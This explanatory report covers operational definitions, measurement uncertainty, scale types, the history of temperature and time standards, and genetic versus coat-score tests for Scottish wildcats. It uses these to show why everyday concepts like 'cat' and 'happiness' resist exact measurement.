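# Why concepts such as "cat" and "happiness" are harder to specify and measure than physical quantities

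## What does it mean to define a concept by a way of measuring it?

Measuring a property means finding out its value by experiment, such as how long a rod is or how much time has passed. Physicists can measure some properties extremely precisely, and have built atomic clocks with an uncertainty below one part in 10¹⁷. But no one has written a definition of "cat" that settles every case, and no scale of happiness is generally accepted. This difficulty matters to economists who want to compare the well-being of countries and, more recently, to developers of AI systems, who have to specify a system's goal in terms a machine can compute.

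A natural guess is that "length" is precise because physicists agreed on how to measure it, and that "happiness" would become precise too if psychologists did the same. Most of the vocabulary needed for the rest of the subject comes from people who developed this idea or argued against it.

### Bridgman's proposal

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman squeezed materials at pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways of measuring pressure before he could say what pressure he had produced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his philosophy grew out of this problem and Einstein's special theory of relativity. Physicists had long called distant events simultaneous without specifying how anyone would check, and Einstein showed that whether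 two such events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving.

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman argued that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, knowing what length is means knowing how to find the length of any given thing. An *operational definition* defines a concept by the procedure for detecting or measuring it.

To measure an iron rod about a metre long, an observer lays a measuring stick against it, marks where the stick ends, moves the stick along and counts how many times it fits. Bridgman pointed out that this description omits many conditions. The stick must be at its standard temperature, or the observer must correct for the difference. If the rod stands upright, the stick shortens slightly under its own weight. The stick must not be a magnet. In principle, the description should even include the path and speed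 at which the observer moves the stick from one position to the next. In practice, people leave this out because experience suggests that it makes no difference, but Bridgman insisted that only experience could show this.

Bridgman concluded that different ways of measuring length strictly define different concepts. He called length measured by laying sticks end to end "tactual" length. A surveyor who sights through a theodolite, an instrument for measuring angles, uses beams of light and assumes that they travel in straight lines, so Bridgman called the result "optical" length. The two give the same numbers wherever anyone can compare them, and he regarded this agreement as a practical excuse for keeping a single name. Nobody can make that comparison for the distance to a remote star.

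### Why psychologists took it up, and the objection

The idea had its largest effect outside physics. In the 1930s behaviourist psychologists saw operational definitions as a way to win their dispute with colleagues who relied on introspection, meaning people's reports of their own inner states. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, could not observe a rat's hunger, so he recorded the time since its last feeding and used that figure to control for hunger in his experiments. The Harvard psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens was probably the most aggressive promoter of operational definitions. He argued that, for scientific purposes, to experience something is to react to it discriminately, since others can observe and record reactions. Bridgman did not want to banish private experience from psychology, and by 1936, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had privately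 given up on Stevens as an ally.

The standard objection starts from Bridgman's own remark about the surveyor. If a concept is the same thing as a procedure, then two procedures always measure two different things. A caliper and a light beam would measure two different lengths, even on the same rod. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued that this would multiply concepts endlessly and defeat one of the main aims of science, which is to connect many observations through a few general laws. Defining a concept by a procedure also makes it impossible to question how well the procedure measures the concept. If "happiness" simply means the score on a particular questionnaire, nobody can ask whether the questionnaire is a good measure of happiness, because it is one by definition.

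It is also unclear what counts as an operation. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that the doctrine rules out too much useful theory if only laboratory procedures count, but almost nothing if pencil-and-paper work and mental acts count as well. The problem is especially serious in psychology, where experiments rely on verbal instructions and answers. An answer on a form is not obviously more respectable than the introspective report it was supposed to replace.

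Bridgman's defenders have a reply to the first objection. He did not deny that two procedures might measure the same underlying thing, but he thought scientists had to show that they did. His own book gives a good example. Physicists cannot directly measure the spacing between planes of atoms in a crystal, around 3 × 10⁻⁸ cm, so they calculate it from X-ray data using the wave theory of light. From that spacing and the crystal's density, they can compute the weights of the atoms, use those weights to predict the densities of other crystals, and compare the predictions with experiment. Bridgman reported that all such checks had succeeded. This seems to provide the web of laws connecting operations that Hempel wanted, and it suggests that the disagreement was partly about where the burden of proof lies.

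The 1927 slogan did not survive as a theory of meaning, though the habit of working with operational definitions did. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that the slogan went too far when taken out of context, and B. F. Skinner, a committed behaviourist, wrote in *Cumulative Record* that it "cannot be taken literally". Uljana Feest, a philosopher who has written a book on operationism, told Sutton (2025), in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, that most psychologists never believed the slogan, even in the early days. They used operational definitions as provisional tools. A researcher who suspects there is a distinct kind of memory picks a test that seems to reveal it, studies what the test picks up, and revises both the test and the concept. On that reading, an operational definition is a starting point for inquiry, and agreeing on one does not by itself make a concept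 precise.

### The rod again, at finer and finer scales

In metrology, the science of measurement, the *measurand* is the particular property that someone sets out to measure, in this case the length of the rod. The *instrument* is the device that responds to it, and a good one responds to little else.

Suppose the instrument is a steel tape that has stretched by one part in a thousand. Its marks are now too far apart, so a rod of exactly 1,000 mm gives readings around 999 mm. If the readings scatter by about 0.1 mm, averaging a hundred of them reduces the scatter to 0.01 mm, because the scatter of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. The average will still be about 1 mm too low. Physicists call the closeness of repeated readings to one another *precision*. Researchers in the human sciences usually call it *reliability* and express it on a scale from 0 to 1,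 for instance by giving people the same test twice and seeing how well the results agree. *Trueness* is how close the average of many readings comes to an accepted reference value. The tape has good precision but poor trueness, and finding the fault requires a better standard, because more readings with the same tape would not reveal it.

A psychologist can compute the reliability of a happiness questionnaire from its own results, but checking its trueness requires a reference value, and no laboratory has one for happiness. Psychologists instead assess construct validity, which is roughly whether the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of happiness.

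The rod itself starts to cause trouble when we measure it more accurately. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard rulebook that metrologists call the GUM, gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. It is published by the JCGM, a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies. We can state the bar's length to the nearest millimetre without specifying any conditions, but to state it to the nearest micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre, we must give the temperature and pressure at which the length holds, and perhaps how the bar is supported. Temperature matters because of thermal expansion. A rod of length *L* changes by Δ*L* = α · *L* · Δ*t* when its temperature changes by Δ*t*, where α is a constant of the material. *Uncertainty and Dimensional Calibrations*, an account of how the US standards institute calibrates length gauges, puts α for steel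 at about 12 millionths per degree Celsius, and iron is close to that. A change of one degree therefore changes the metre rod's length by about 12 micrometres.

"The length of the rod at room temperature" thus describes a range of lengths. If room temperature means anything from 18 to 25 °C, the range spans about 84 micrometres, and even a perfect instrument would not narrow it. This range is the *definitional uncertainty*, the spread of values left open because the description of the measurand contains limited detail. A more detailed description would narrow it. Industry has used 20 °C as the reference temperature for length since 1931. Doiron (2007), in *20 °C*, traces this standard to twenty years of discussion and negotiation, before which several standard temperatures were in use.

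Specifying the rod's length to a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre, requires still more detail. At this scale, a temperature change of less than a ten-thousandth of a degree alters the measured length. According to *Length and Dimensional Measurements at NIST*, laboratories could reproduce the temperature scale itself at 20 °C only about that well, so the limits on temperature also limit the definition of length. The description must also specify which points on the ends to measure between, because no end face is perfectly flat and the distance depends on the points chosen. Bridgman described a similar progression with stacked gauge blocks. One first wipes off the dirt, then worries about films of moisture and gas, and finally finds that the blocks consist of atoms and have no definite boundaries. Length at that point is "a hazy thing". Physical quantities therefore have fuzzy edges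 too, but with the rod one can say where the fuzziness begins, and adding "at 20 °C" to the definition loses nothing anyone cares about.

Defining happiness by a way of measuring it loses some of what people mean by the word. The question "How happy was she on Tuesday?" could be about her feelings hour by hour or her verdict on the day as a whole. A researcher can remove this definitional uncertainty by stipulating that the answer is the average of hourly ratings from 0 to 10, but people may reasonably reply that this is no longer quite what they were asking about.

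### Must there be one true value?

Metrologists disagree about how to describe a measurand whose definition allows a range of values. The GUM defines uncertainty as a parameter, such as a standard deviation, that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. A later introductory volume, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), describes it as "the doubt about the true value of the measurand" that remains after measuring.

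Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, object to the change. They belong to the working group that maintains the official vocabulary of metrology, but they write in their own names. They object that a doubt is a state of mind, whereas laboratories report standard deviations, and that the new wording ties uncertainty to something nobody can know. Their most important objection here is that it presupposes a single true value. They point out that most measurands in daily life have non-zero definitional uncertainty, so there is no unique value to be in doubt about. They suspect that the new wording comes from estimation theory, which typically assumes that the quantity being estimated has one true value, and they argue that metrologists should fit their mathematics to the world rather than the reverse. They take no position on whether true values exist.

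*Measurement uncertainty redefined* (Possolo, 2025) presents the case for the new wording, traces it mainly to an earlier critique of the old definition, and connects uncertainty with incomplete knowledge. The old and new texts also differ less sharply than Mari and colleagues suggest. In the 2008 edition, JCGM already limited its main concern to quantities with "an essentially unique value" and treated "value" and "true value" as equivalent terms. It also noted that people evaluate uncertainty from the same data whichever concept of it they prefer. The dispute therefore matters very little for the iron rod, because anyone who dislikes a range can specify the temperature and end points precisely enough to make the range negligible. It matters more for happiness. If there is no single true value of someone's happiness on Tuesday, the 2023 wording leaves it unclear what uncertainty about that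 happiness means, whereas the older wording still allows a range.

### Four kinds of scale

Specifying the measurand still leaves open what sort of numbers one gets. Stevens (1946) took up this question in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, after a British committee of physicists and psychologists had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured and failed to agree. He had a stake in the debate because the committee's test case was a loudness scale he had helped create. He proposed that measurement is any assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and that the useful question is which rules. He distinguished four types of scale by what one must be able to establish about the things being measured, and by which changes to the numbers preserve the information.

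| Scale | What one must be able to establish | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same in kind | Any relabelling, one label for one label | Numbers for types or classes |
| Ordinal | Also which of two is greater | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also whether two differences are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another | Temperature in Celsius |
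| Ratio | Also whether two ratios are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length of the rod |

The rod's length belongs on the last row, because a rod that is twice as long as another in centimetres is also twice as long in inches. Happiness belongs at least on the ordinal row, since people can often say that they were happier on one day than on another. Whether it belongs on a later row is a hard question, and the answer affects even simple calculations such as averages. Suppose Ann is "fairly happy" on both days of a weekend, while Ben is "unhappy" on one and "very happy" on the other. If we score the three answers 1, 2 and 3, both people average 2, but if we score them 1, 2 and 5, which keeps the same order, Ben averages 3. Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that averaging them was, strictly, illegitimate, but he admitted that researchers often got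 useful results by doing so. Some statisticians reject the typology as a guide to which calculations to allow. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that it ignores both old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Even if they are right, the four types can still describe what a set of numbers represents, which is how this report uses them.

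"Cat" belongs in the nominal row. We can ask whether two animals are both cats, but the answer doesn't put them in order and has no unit. Stevens counted such sorting as a primitive kind of measurement, but said he had no quarrel with people who didn't. For now, JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), a draft of the next edition of the official vocabulary, limits measurement to properties that can at least be put in order, and calls sorting by kind "examination" instead. The member organisations held strong opinions on both sides. The standards bodies ISO/IEC opened a five-month ballot on the new edition in April 2026.

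The concept "cat" is abstract, even though each cat is a physical object whose mass and length a vet can measure on ratio scales. Being a cat is not an amount of anything, so there is no standard unit of it to compare an animal with, as there is for mass. The word names a class, defined by a rule for sorting animals that people more or less share. Where the rule lacks detail, it leaves some animals unsorted, perhaps including the offspring of a house cat and a wildcat, whereas the length of a rod at room temperature has a spread of values. Weighing such an animal more precisely would not settle whether it is a cat.

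## How did physical quantities come to be measured so precisely?

Temperature used to be much vaguer than it is now. Like happiness, it began as something people felt, and the first people to put numbers on it did not know what the numbers measured. It took about 350 years to get from glass tubes of alcohol to a unit based on a constant of nature. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, covers the early part of this history, especially how anyone could tell a good thermometer from a bad one before there were any good ones.

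### Finding something that stays at one temperature

The earliest instruments for temperature, which Chang calls thermoscopes, showed whether one thing was warmer than another but had no agreed numbers. In Stevens's terms, they gave an ordinal scale. People first trusted them because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch, and later used them to correct it. If someone holds one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, it feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. The liquid in a thermoscope placed in the bowl stands at a single height, so it made sense to trust the thermoscope over the hands.

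Thermometer makers needed *fixed points*, phenomena that always occur at the same temperature, so that people in London and Paris could mark the same temperatures on their tubes. Seventeenth-century proposals included the melting of butter and the air in deep cellars, and Newton used the heat of the human body. But proving that body heat varied required a thermometer, which itself needed fixed points.

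Even boiling water was an unreliable fixed point for thermometers, because its temperature varied with the conditions. One eighteenth-century thermometer by the London maker George Adams has two boiling marks, at 204 °F for water beginning to boil and at 212 °F for water boiling vehemently. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air was affecting the results, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. The water then reached about 112 °C before boiling explosively. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled more than a degree hotter in a glass vessel than in a metal one. In the 1860s Louis Dufour heated drops of water suspended in oil to 178 °C without boiling them.

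The practical solution came from a committee that the Royal Society appointed in 1776, chaired by the chemist Henry Cavendish. The committee recommended holding the thermometer in the steam above the water, at a stated air pressure, because the steam's temperature was much steadier than the water's, though its members did not fully understand why. Around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam can cool well below the boiling point without condensing if the air contains no dust. Laboratories are dusty, so the problem had never come up, and thermometer makers had relied on this fixed point for a century before anyone could explain why it worked.

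### Checking a thermometer without a better one

Two fixed points give two marks on the thermometer's tube. Makers divided the space between them into equal parts, which is correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. Liquids differ in how their expansion varies with temperature, so thermometers that agree at the fixed points can disagree between them. Chang reproduces figures from an 1836 textbook by Gabriel Lamé for thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26.

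At most one of them can be right, and there is no obvious way to find out which. To check whether mercury expands evenly, an experimenter must plot its volume against temperature, which requires another way to measure temperature. The same problem arises for any quantity that people infer from something easier to observe. They need the law connecting the two, but they cannot test that law without already having values for the quantity they want to measure.

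De Luc tried to escape the circularity by mixing water at different temperatures. Equal weights of water at 0° and 100° should settle at 50°. He made such mixtures and found that the mercury thermometer came closest to the calculated value. But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature, and testing that assumption also requires a thermometer. John Dalton, the chemist known for his atomic theory, rejected the assumption.

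In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. If two well-made mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one must be wrong, and an observer can see this without knowing the bath's temperature. Regnault built mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass. They agreed at the two fixed points used to calibrate them but differed by several degrees above 300 °C, because each kind of glass expands differently. He then built air thermometers containing air at different densities. These agreed to within a few tenths of a degree over the same range, so he adopted air thermometers.

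This test checks a thermometer's reliability. Regnault knew that it could rule out a type of thermometer but could not show that any type gave the true temperature, so air thermometers might have been wrong all along. The test took him years of tedious work, but it was still far better than arguing about the nature of heat.

Another check is to compare methods that work on different principles. The potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were too hot for mercury thermometers because mercury boils and glass melts at such temperatures. In 1782 he published a method based on the shrinkage of small pieces of clay. By his conversion to ordinary degrees, cast iron melted at 17,977 °F. Other investigators then tried the expansion of platinum, the expansion of air, and the heat that hot metal gives up to ice or water. Their results differed, and none of these methods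 had a better claim to be right than Wedgwood's. But the results clustered at a few thousand degrees, far below his figure, and his method fell out of use. The modern value for cast iron is around 2,100 °F. Wedgwood had also relied on a particular Cornish clay that he had trouble matching when he needed more, which would have made his thermometer a poor standard even if it had been accurate, because other people couldn't reliably reproduce it.

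### From a substance to a law

Regnault's scale was consistent, but it was still a scale of how air behaves. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, complained in 1848 that physicists had an arbitrary series of numbered points and no principle behind it. He found one in the theory of heat engines. An engine takes heat *Q*₁ from a hot body, turns part of it into work, and passes the remainder, *Q*₂, to a colder body. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the performance of the best possible engine depends only on the two temperatures. It does not matter whether steam, air or anything else drives it. Thomson therefore let the engine define the temperatures, and by 1854 he had settled on

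*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂.

If an ideal engine takes in 373 joules of heat at the boiling point of water and gives out 273 joules at the freezing point, then the first temperature is 373/273 times the second. Defining temperature by this ratio of heats gives a ratio scale that does not depend on the properties of any particular substance.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and the physicist James Joule compared real thermometers with Thomson's scale indirectly. They forced gas through a porous plug and measured how much its temperature changed. A theoretically perfect gas would stay at the same temperature, and a thermometer filled with it would agree exactly with Thomson's scale. Air cooled slightly, and they used the amount of cooling to calculate how far an air thermometer departed from that scale. The correction between the freezing and boiling points of water was a few hundredths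 of a degree.

They measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so they were using an uncorrected instrument to find its own correction. This resembles the earlier circularity but introduces much less error. If the correction is 0.04 degrees and the thermometer used to find it is off by one per cent, the corrected reading is off by only 0.0004 degrees. Repeating the measurement with the corrected thermometer would reduce that error further. In what Chang calls *epistemic iteration*, people start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The method does not guarantee success. If the corrections had grown with each round, or if different gases had led to different scales, physicists would have had reason to doubt that there was a single quantity to measure.

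The modern kelvin rests on the same kind of law. In 1954 the General Conference on Weights and Measures defined the unit by setting the triple point of water, the one temperature at which ice, liquid and vapour can exist together, at exactly 273.16 kelvins. But natural water contains varying amounts of the heavy isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen, which shift the triple point slightly, so in 2005 metrologists specified how much of each isotope the water should contain.

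In 2019 the Boltzmann constant *k*, which links temperature to energy, replaced water as the basis for defining the kelvin. The atoms of a simple gas at temperature *T* have an average kinetic energy of (3/2)*kT*. The new definition fixes *k* at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so one kelvin is the change in temperature that changes *kT* by that many joules.

Before fixing the value of *k*, physicists had to measure it as well as they could using the old kelvin. One method uses the speed of sound. In a gas such as argon or helium at low pressure, the speed *u* obeys *u*² = (5/3)*kT*/*m*, where *m* is the mass of an atom, so an experimenter who measures *u* at the triple point can calculate *k*. A second method uses the tiny random voltage that jostling electrons produce in a resistor, and a third uses the way a gas responds to an electric field. The committee in charge of the kelvin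 would not go ahead until the combined uncertainty was below one part in a million and at least two fundamentally different methods had each reached three parts in a million. These methods have very little in common except the theory that connects them to temperature, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Their agreement is therefore much better evidence of trueness than the agreement Regnault found among air thermometers.

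Even so, temperature is measured billions of times less precisely than time. The strength of gravity, Newton's constant *G*, is known much less precisely still. Physicists know it only to about two parts in 100,000, and careful experiments have disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties. The law containing *G* is over three hundred years old, but a good law has not been enough to make the measurement precise, because gravity is very weak and nobody can shield an apparatus from it.

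### The second

Time had an early advantage because everyone could use the turning Earth as a clock. Until 1960 a second was 1/86,400 of an average solar day. But astronomers had compared the Earth's rotation with the motions of the Moon and planets and found that the rotation was slightly irregular, so they switched to a second based on the Earth's orbit around the Sun. That second was steadier, but it took years of observations to determine.

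Louis Essen and Jack Parry had meanwhile built a working caesium clock at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1955. A caesium atom in its lowest state can have either of two slightly different energies, and microwaves of the right frequency make it switch from one to the other. The clock varies the frequency of its microwaves, detects how many atoms switch, and settles on the frequency that switches the most. Electronics count the cycles. Essen and Parry worked with astronomers at the US Naval Observatory, who were tracking the Moon, to find out how many cycles fitted into the astronomical second. In 1958 they published a figure of 9,192,631,770, give or take 20, with most of the uncertainty coming from the astronomy.

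In 1967 the General Conference reversed the relationship by defining the second as "the duration of 9 192 631 770 periods" of this radiation from caesium-133, as CGPM's *On the future redefinition of the second* (2022) recounts. The "give or take 20" disappeared because the number was now true by definition. Any uncertainty in the astronomical second now concerned the motions of the Earth and the Moon, not the definition of the unit.

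All atoms of caesium-133 are identical, so a laboratory in Brazil does not need to borrow a standard from Paris, but it does need great skill. The definition of the second refers to an undisturbed atom, while real atoms are exposed to magnetic fields and to heat radiation from their surroundings. At room temperature, that radiation alone shifts the frequency by nearly two parts in 10¹⁴. The best caesium clocks have an uncertainty of around one part in 10¹⁶, so their builders must know the shift to about one per cent, which requires a good thermometer. Measuring one quantity more precisely often depends on measuring another well.

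Optical clocks use visible or ultraviolet light instead of microwaves. The light in an aluminium clock oscillates about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ times a second, about 120,000 times faster than the microwaves in a caesium clock. An error of one cycle per second is therefore about one part in 10¹⁰ for caesium but only one part in 10¹⁵ for aluminium. Marshall and colleagues at the US standards institute, NIST, reported the best result so far in *High-Stability Single-Ion Clock with 5.5×10⁻¹⁹ Systematic Uncertainty* (2025). Their clock holds one charged aluminium atom next to a charged magnesium atom. Aluminium keeps time well but is hard to cool and observe with lasers, so they cool the magnesium, which cools the aluminium, and use the magnesium to read the aluminium's state. They also rebuilt the trap to reduce unwanted motion, changed the vacuum chamber to remove stray hydrogen, and used light from a steadier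 laser in a nearby laboratory, delivered through an optical fibre. An error of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ would add up to one second in about 58 billion years.

Marshall and colleagues calculated that figure by listing every effect they knew of that could shift their clock's frequency, estimating how well they had corrected for each, and combining the estimates. The figure would therefore not include an effect that nobody has thought of. They could not check the clock against a better one, because none exists. The figure also doesn't describe how accurately they can produce the official second. That second is defined as a number of caesium cycles, so no clock can realise it better than the best caesium clocks do.

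At this level, the clock's height also matters. According to general relativity, raising a clock by a height *h* makes it run faster by a fraction *gh*/*c*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *c* is the speed of light. For one centimetre this is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸, twice the uncertainty of the aluminium clock. To compare such clocks, two laboratories must in effect know the difference in height between the clocks to within half a centimetre. As with the iron rod, better instruments require a more detailed specification of the measurand.

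### Getting the unit to everyone else

Very few people who measure time or temperature own a caesium clock or an apparatus for measuring the speed of sound in argon. They rely on a *calibration chain*. A national laboratory realises the unit and uses it to calibrate a reference instrument, a commercial laboratory uses that instrument to calibrate its own, and a factory or hospital sends its thermometers to the commercial laboratory. Each step adds some uncertainty. If the uncertainties are *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ and the errors are independent, the total is √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + *u*₃²). The largest uncertainty dominates this total. With uncertainties of 1, 5 and 20 thousandths of a degree, the total is 20.6 thousandths, so the first two steps add very little to the user's uncertainty. A calibration chain also lets the owner of the stretched steel tape from the previous section solve the problem by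 sending the tape to someone with a better one.

Atomic clocks also help set the time standard they are checked against. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, combines readings from more than 400 atomic clocks around the world into International Atomic Time. It uses the best caesium clocks to check that the seconds of this timescale are the right length. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time in most countries, runs at the same rate. The BIPM regularly reports to national laboratories how far their clocks differ from UTC.

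The BIPM dates from the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty. Daily Science's *La seconde intercalaire va désormais durer… une heure* (2026) describes the BIPM's job as making sure people can compare measurements from different countries and relate them to common references. Its highest authority is the General Conference, where member states vote every four to six years.

Some of the conference's decisions are matters of convenience. Because the Earth's rotation is irregular, timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to UTC since 1972 to keep it close to the position of the Sun. These cause faults in computer networks. BIPM's *Projets de résolution* (2026), the draft resolutions for the 2026 conference, cited an expert estimate that the chance of having to remove a second, which timekeepers have never done, would reach 30 per cent by 2035. It said that preparing for this could cost industry about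 as much as the millennium bug. On 15 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu à partir de 2027* (2026), the delegates voted to end leap seconds from 20 May 2027. UTC may now drift up to an hour from the Earth's rotation, which should take several centuries.

This decision did not change the length of the second, and no experiment could have shown it to be right or wrong. But a standard is only useful if people adopt it, whatever the conference votes for, and the drafters worried that without the decision, some organisations might give up on UTC and use the time from navigation satellites instead. That would have seriously damaged the idea of an international standard.

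### Why the second still depends on caesium

Caesium still defines the second, although optical clocks have been up to 100 times more accurate than caesium clocks for several years. In 2022 the General Conference asked for a proposal by 2026 on which atom, or group of atoms, should replace caesium, aiming to adopt a new definition in 2030. The proposal was not ready in time. In the draft resolution on the second for the October 2026 meeting, BIPM stated that scientists had not agreed on whether to use one kind of atom or several, or on which atoms to prefer in either case.

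A definition of the second based on one atom would look much like the present one, but with a larger number. Strontium and ytterbium are among the candidates, and many laboratories have worked for years on one or the other. A definition based on several atoms would fix a weighted average of their frequencies. This would avoid choosing one atom and could accommodate later improvements, but it is harder to explain, and a laboratory with a single type of clock would need to know the ratios between the frequencies to use it.

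A vote could fairly easily settle which atom to choose if all the clocks worked as well as their builders believe. The more serious obstacle is that some of them disagree with each other. The draft refers to "noticeable inconsistencies" in comparisons between optical clocks and in the worldwide set of frequency ratios. Those ratios allow a version of Regnault's test with about fifteen more decimal places, because they do not depend on the definition of the second. If one laboratory measures the frequency of strontium divided by that of ytterbium, another measures ytterbium divided by aluminium, and a third measures aluminium divided by strontium, the three results multiplied together must equal 1. If the product differs from 1 by more than the stated uncertainties allow, someone has missed an effect.

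The Consultative Committee for Time and Frequency, a group of specialists that advises on time, was blunter than the resolution's drafters. CCTF (2025) called some of the criteria for a new definition "far from being fulfilled". For example, nobody had yet compared clocks of the same type from different laboratories with an uncertainty below 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is about nine times the uncertainty Marshall and colleagues give for their single clock. The larger number seems more relevant for defining a unit, since a unit has to be the same in different places. CCTF also noted that optical clocks were not yet being used regularly, at the required accuracy, to calibrate International Atomic Time, though it thought coordinated work could realistically meet such criteria by 2030.

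The timetable has become slightly more cautious. The aim in the 2022 resolution was to adopt a new definition in 2030. The 2026 draft calls for work towards a proposal to present at the 2030 conference, with a proposed date for putting it into effect. In a talk at *Special Session*, a meeting on the redefinition, committee president Noël Dimarcq still gave 2030 as the target, provided that specialists agree on an option and the clocks meet all the mandatory criteria.

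When the change comes, most people will not notice it. Metrologists will choose the new number so that the new second matches the old one as closely as caesium clocks can measure, just as their predecessors chose 9,192,631,770 to match the astronomers' second. Times measured in seconds since 1967 will therefore remain valid.

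## Can "cat" be defined exactly?

The most straightforward way to define "cat" would be to list its defining features. Every cat would have to have all of them, and nothing else could have them all. Philosophers call such features *necessary and sufficient conditions*. For example, an odd number is defined as a whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. The classical view, which Koriat and Sorka (2017) describe as dominant until the 1970s, holds that every concept has a definition of this kind. On this view, anything that lacks even one defining feature falls outside the concept, so the boundary is always sharp.

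### A list of features

Suppose we define a cat as a small, furry, four-legged, meat-eating mammal with a tail, retractable claws and a miaow. A cat that has lost a leg in an accident is still a cat. Sphynx cats have almost no fur, many Manx cats have no tail, and some cats never miaow. If we drop the features these cats lack, we are left with "small meat-eating mammal with retractable claws", which also fits other animals, such as the genet, a spotted relative of the civet.

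We could say instead that a cat *normally* has four legs and fur. That is true, but we must already know which animals are cats to find out what is normal for them. Adding details of the skull and teeth, as zoologists do, would exclude the genet, but it would also exclude a cat born with a badly deformed jaw. Also, very few people who use the word "cat" correctly know anything about cats' teeth.

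The word "cat" also has several senses. Zoologists include lions and tigers in the cat family, but in everyday speech "cat" usually means the domestic cat. A dictionary can resolve this ambiguity by defining each sense separately, but each sense still has unclear cases. The ones below mostly concern the domestic cat and its nearest wild relatives.

### Descent, and the Scottish wildcat

Ancestry is a more promising test, but it doesn't give an exact definition either. The hairless cat and the three-legged cat both had cats for parents, and the genet did not. But "a cat is anything whose parents were cats" defines cats in terms of cats, and it implies that cats go back forever, when their distant ancestors were fish. Cats descend from animals that were not cats, yet presumably no mother ever belonged to a different species from her kitten. The change took many generations, and a line between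 any two of them would be arbitrary.

A biologist could avoid this problem by starting from the cats alive on a particular date and counting their descendants, but would still have to classify animals of mixed descent. This is a practical problem in Scotland. The European wildcat, *Felis silvestris*, survives in Britain only in the Highlands, where it interbreeds with domestic cats, so conservationists have to decide which animals count as wildcats. They have been releasing wildcats into the Cairngorms since 2023. Sohail (2026), in *50 wildcats released into Scottish Highlands in major conservation milestone*, reports that they have released 50, and Smith (2026), in *Wildcat conservationists hail breeding success in Highlands*, reports that 44 kittens have been born in the wild so far.

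*Distinguishing the victim from the threat* (Senn, Ghazali and colleagues, 2018) compared the two tests that Scottish conservationists were using. One is a coat score, which gives up to three points for each of seven features, such as stripes and spots, for a maximum of 21. The zoologists who devised it required 19 points for a wildcat. Scotland's conservation plan lowered this to 17, accepting some domestic ancestry for practical reasons, and some surveys have used 14. In one survey of 45 cats, six counted as wildcats when the cut-off was 19, and 22 did when it was 14.

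The other test is genetic. It examines 35 places in the genome where wildcats and domestic cats tend to differ, and a computer program estimates *Q*, the share of an animal's ancestry that comes from wildcats. *Q* runs from 0 for a domestic cat to 1 for a wildcat. A kitten with one parent of each kind should score about 0.5. If it later mates with a wildcat, their kittens will average 0.75, and if those also mate with wildcats, the next generation will average 0.875. Each further generation of mating with wildcats halves the average domestic share but never brings it to zero.

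The program also gives a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. An animal counts as a wildcat if the bottom of this range is at least 0.75, as a domestic cat if the top is no more than 0.25, and otherwise as a hybrid. A cat with an estimate of 0.8 and a range from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore counts as a hybrid.

Senn and colleagues had both scores for 130 cats, some alive, some killed on roads and some from museum collections.

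| | Coat score of 17 or more | Coat score below 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcat by the genetic test | 58 | 17 |
| Not a wildcat by the genetic test | 5 | 50 |

The two tests give different results for 22 of the 130 cats. That is more than a quarter of the 80 that passed at least one test and so might be called wildcats. Senn and colleagues think this is probably because a small number of genes control the coat. As the two populations mix over many generations, those genes become separated from the rest of the wildcat's genome, so a cat can inherit the stripes with little other wildcat DNA.

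Better genetics would not remove the disagreement. Senn and colleagues retested 76 cats with 3,097 markers instead of 35 and got very similar scores. All 27 cats previously classed as wildcats passed again, and three of the 38 hybrids moved into the wildcat group, with estimates between 0.764 and 0.767. The geneticists also faced the same circularity as the makers of thermometers, because choosing good markers requires animals that are definitely wildcats, and those are hard to find. They repeated the analysis without any reference animals and again got nearly the same scores. Like Regnault's test, this shows that the measurement is consistent, but it cannot show that 0.75 is the right cut-off.

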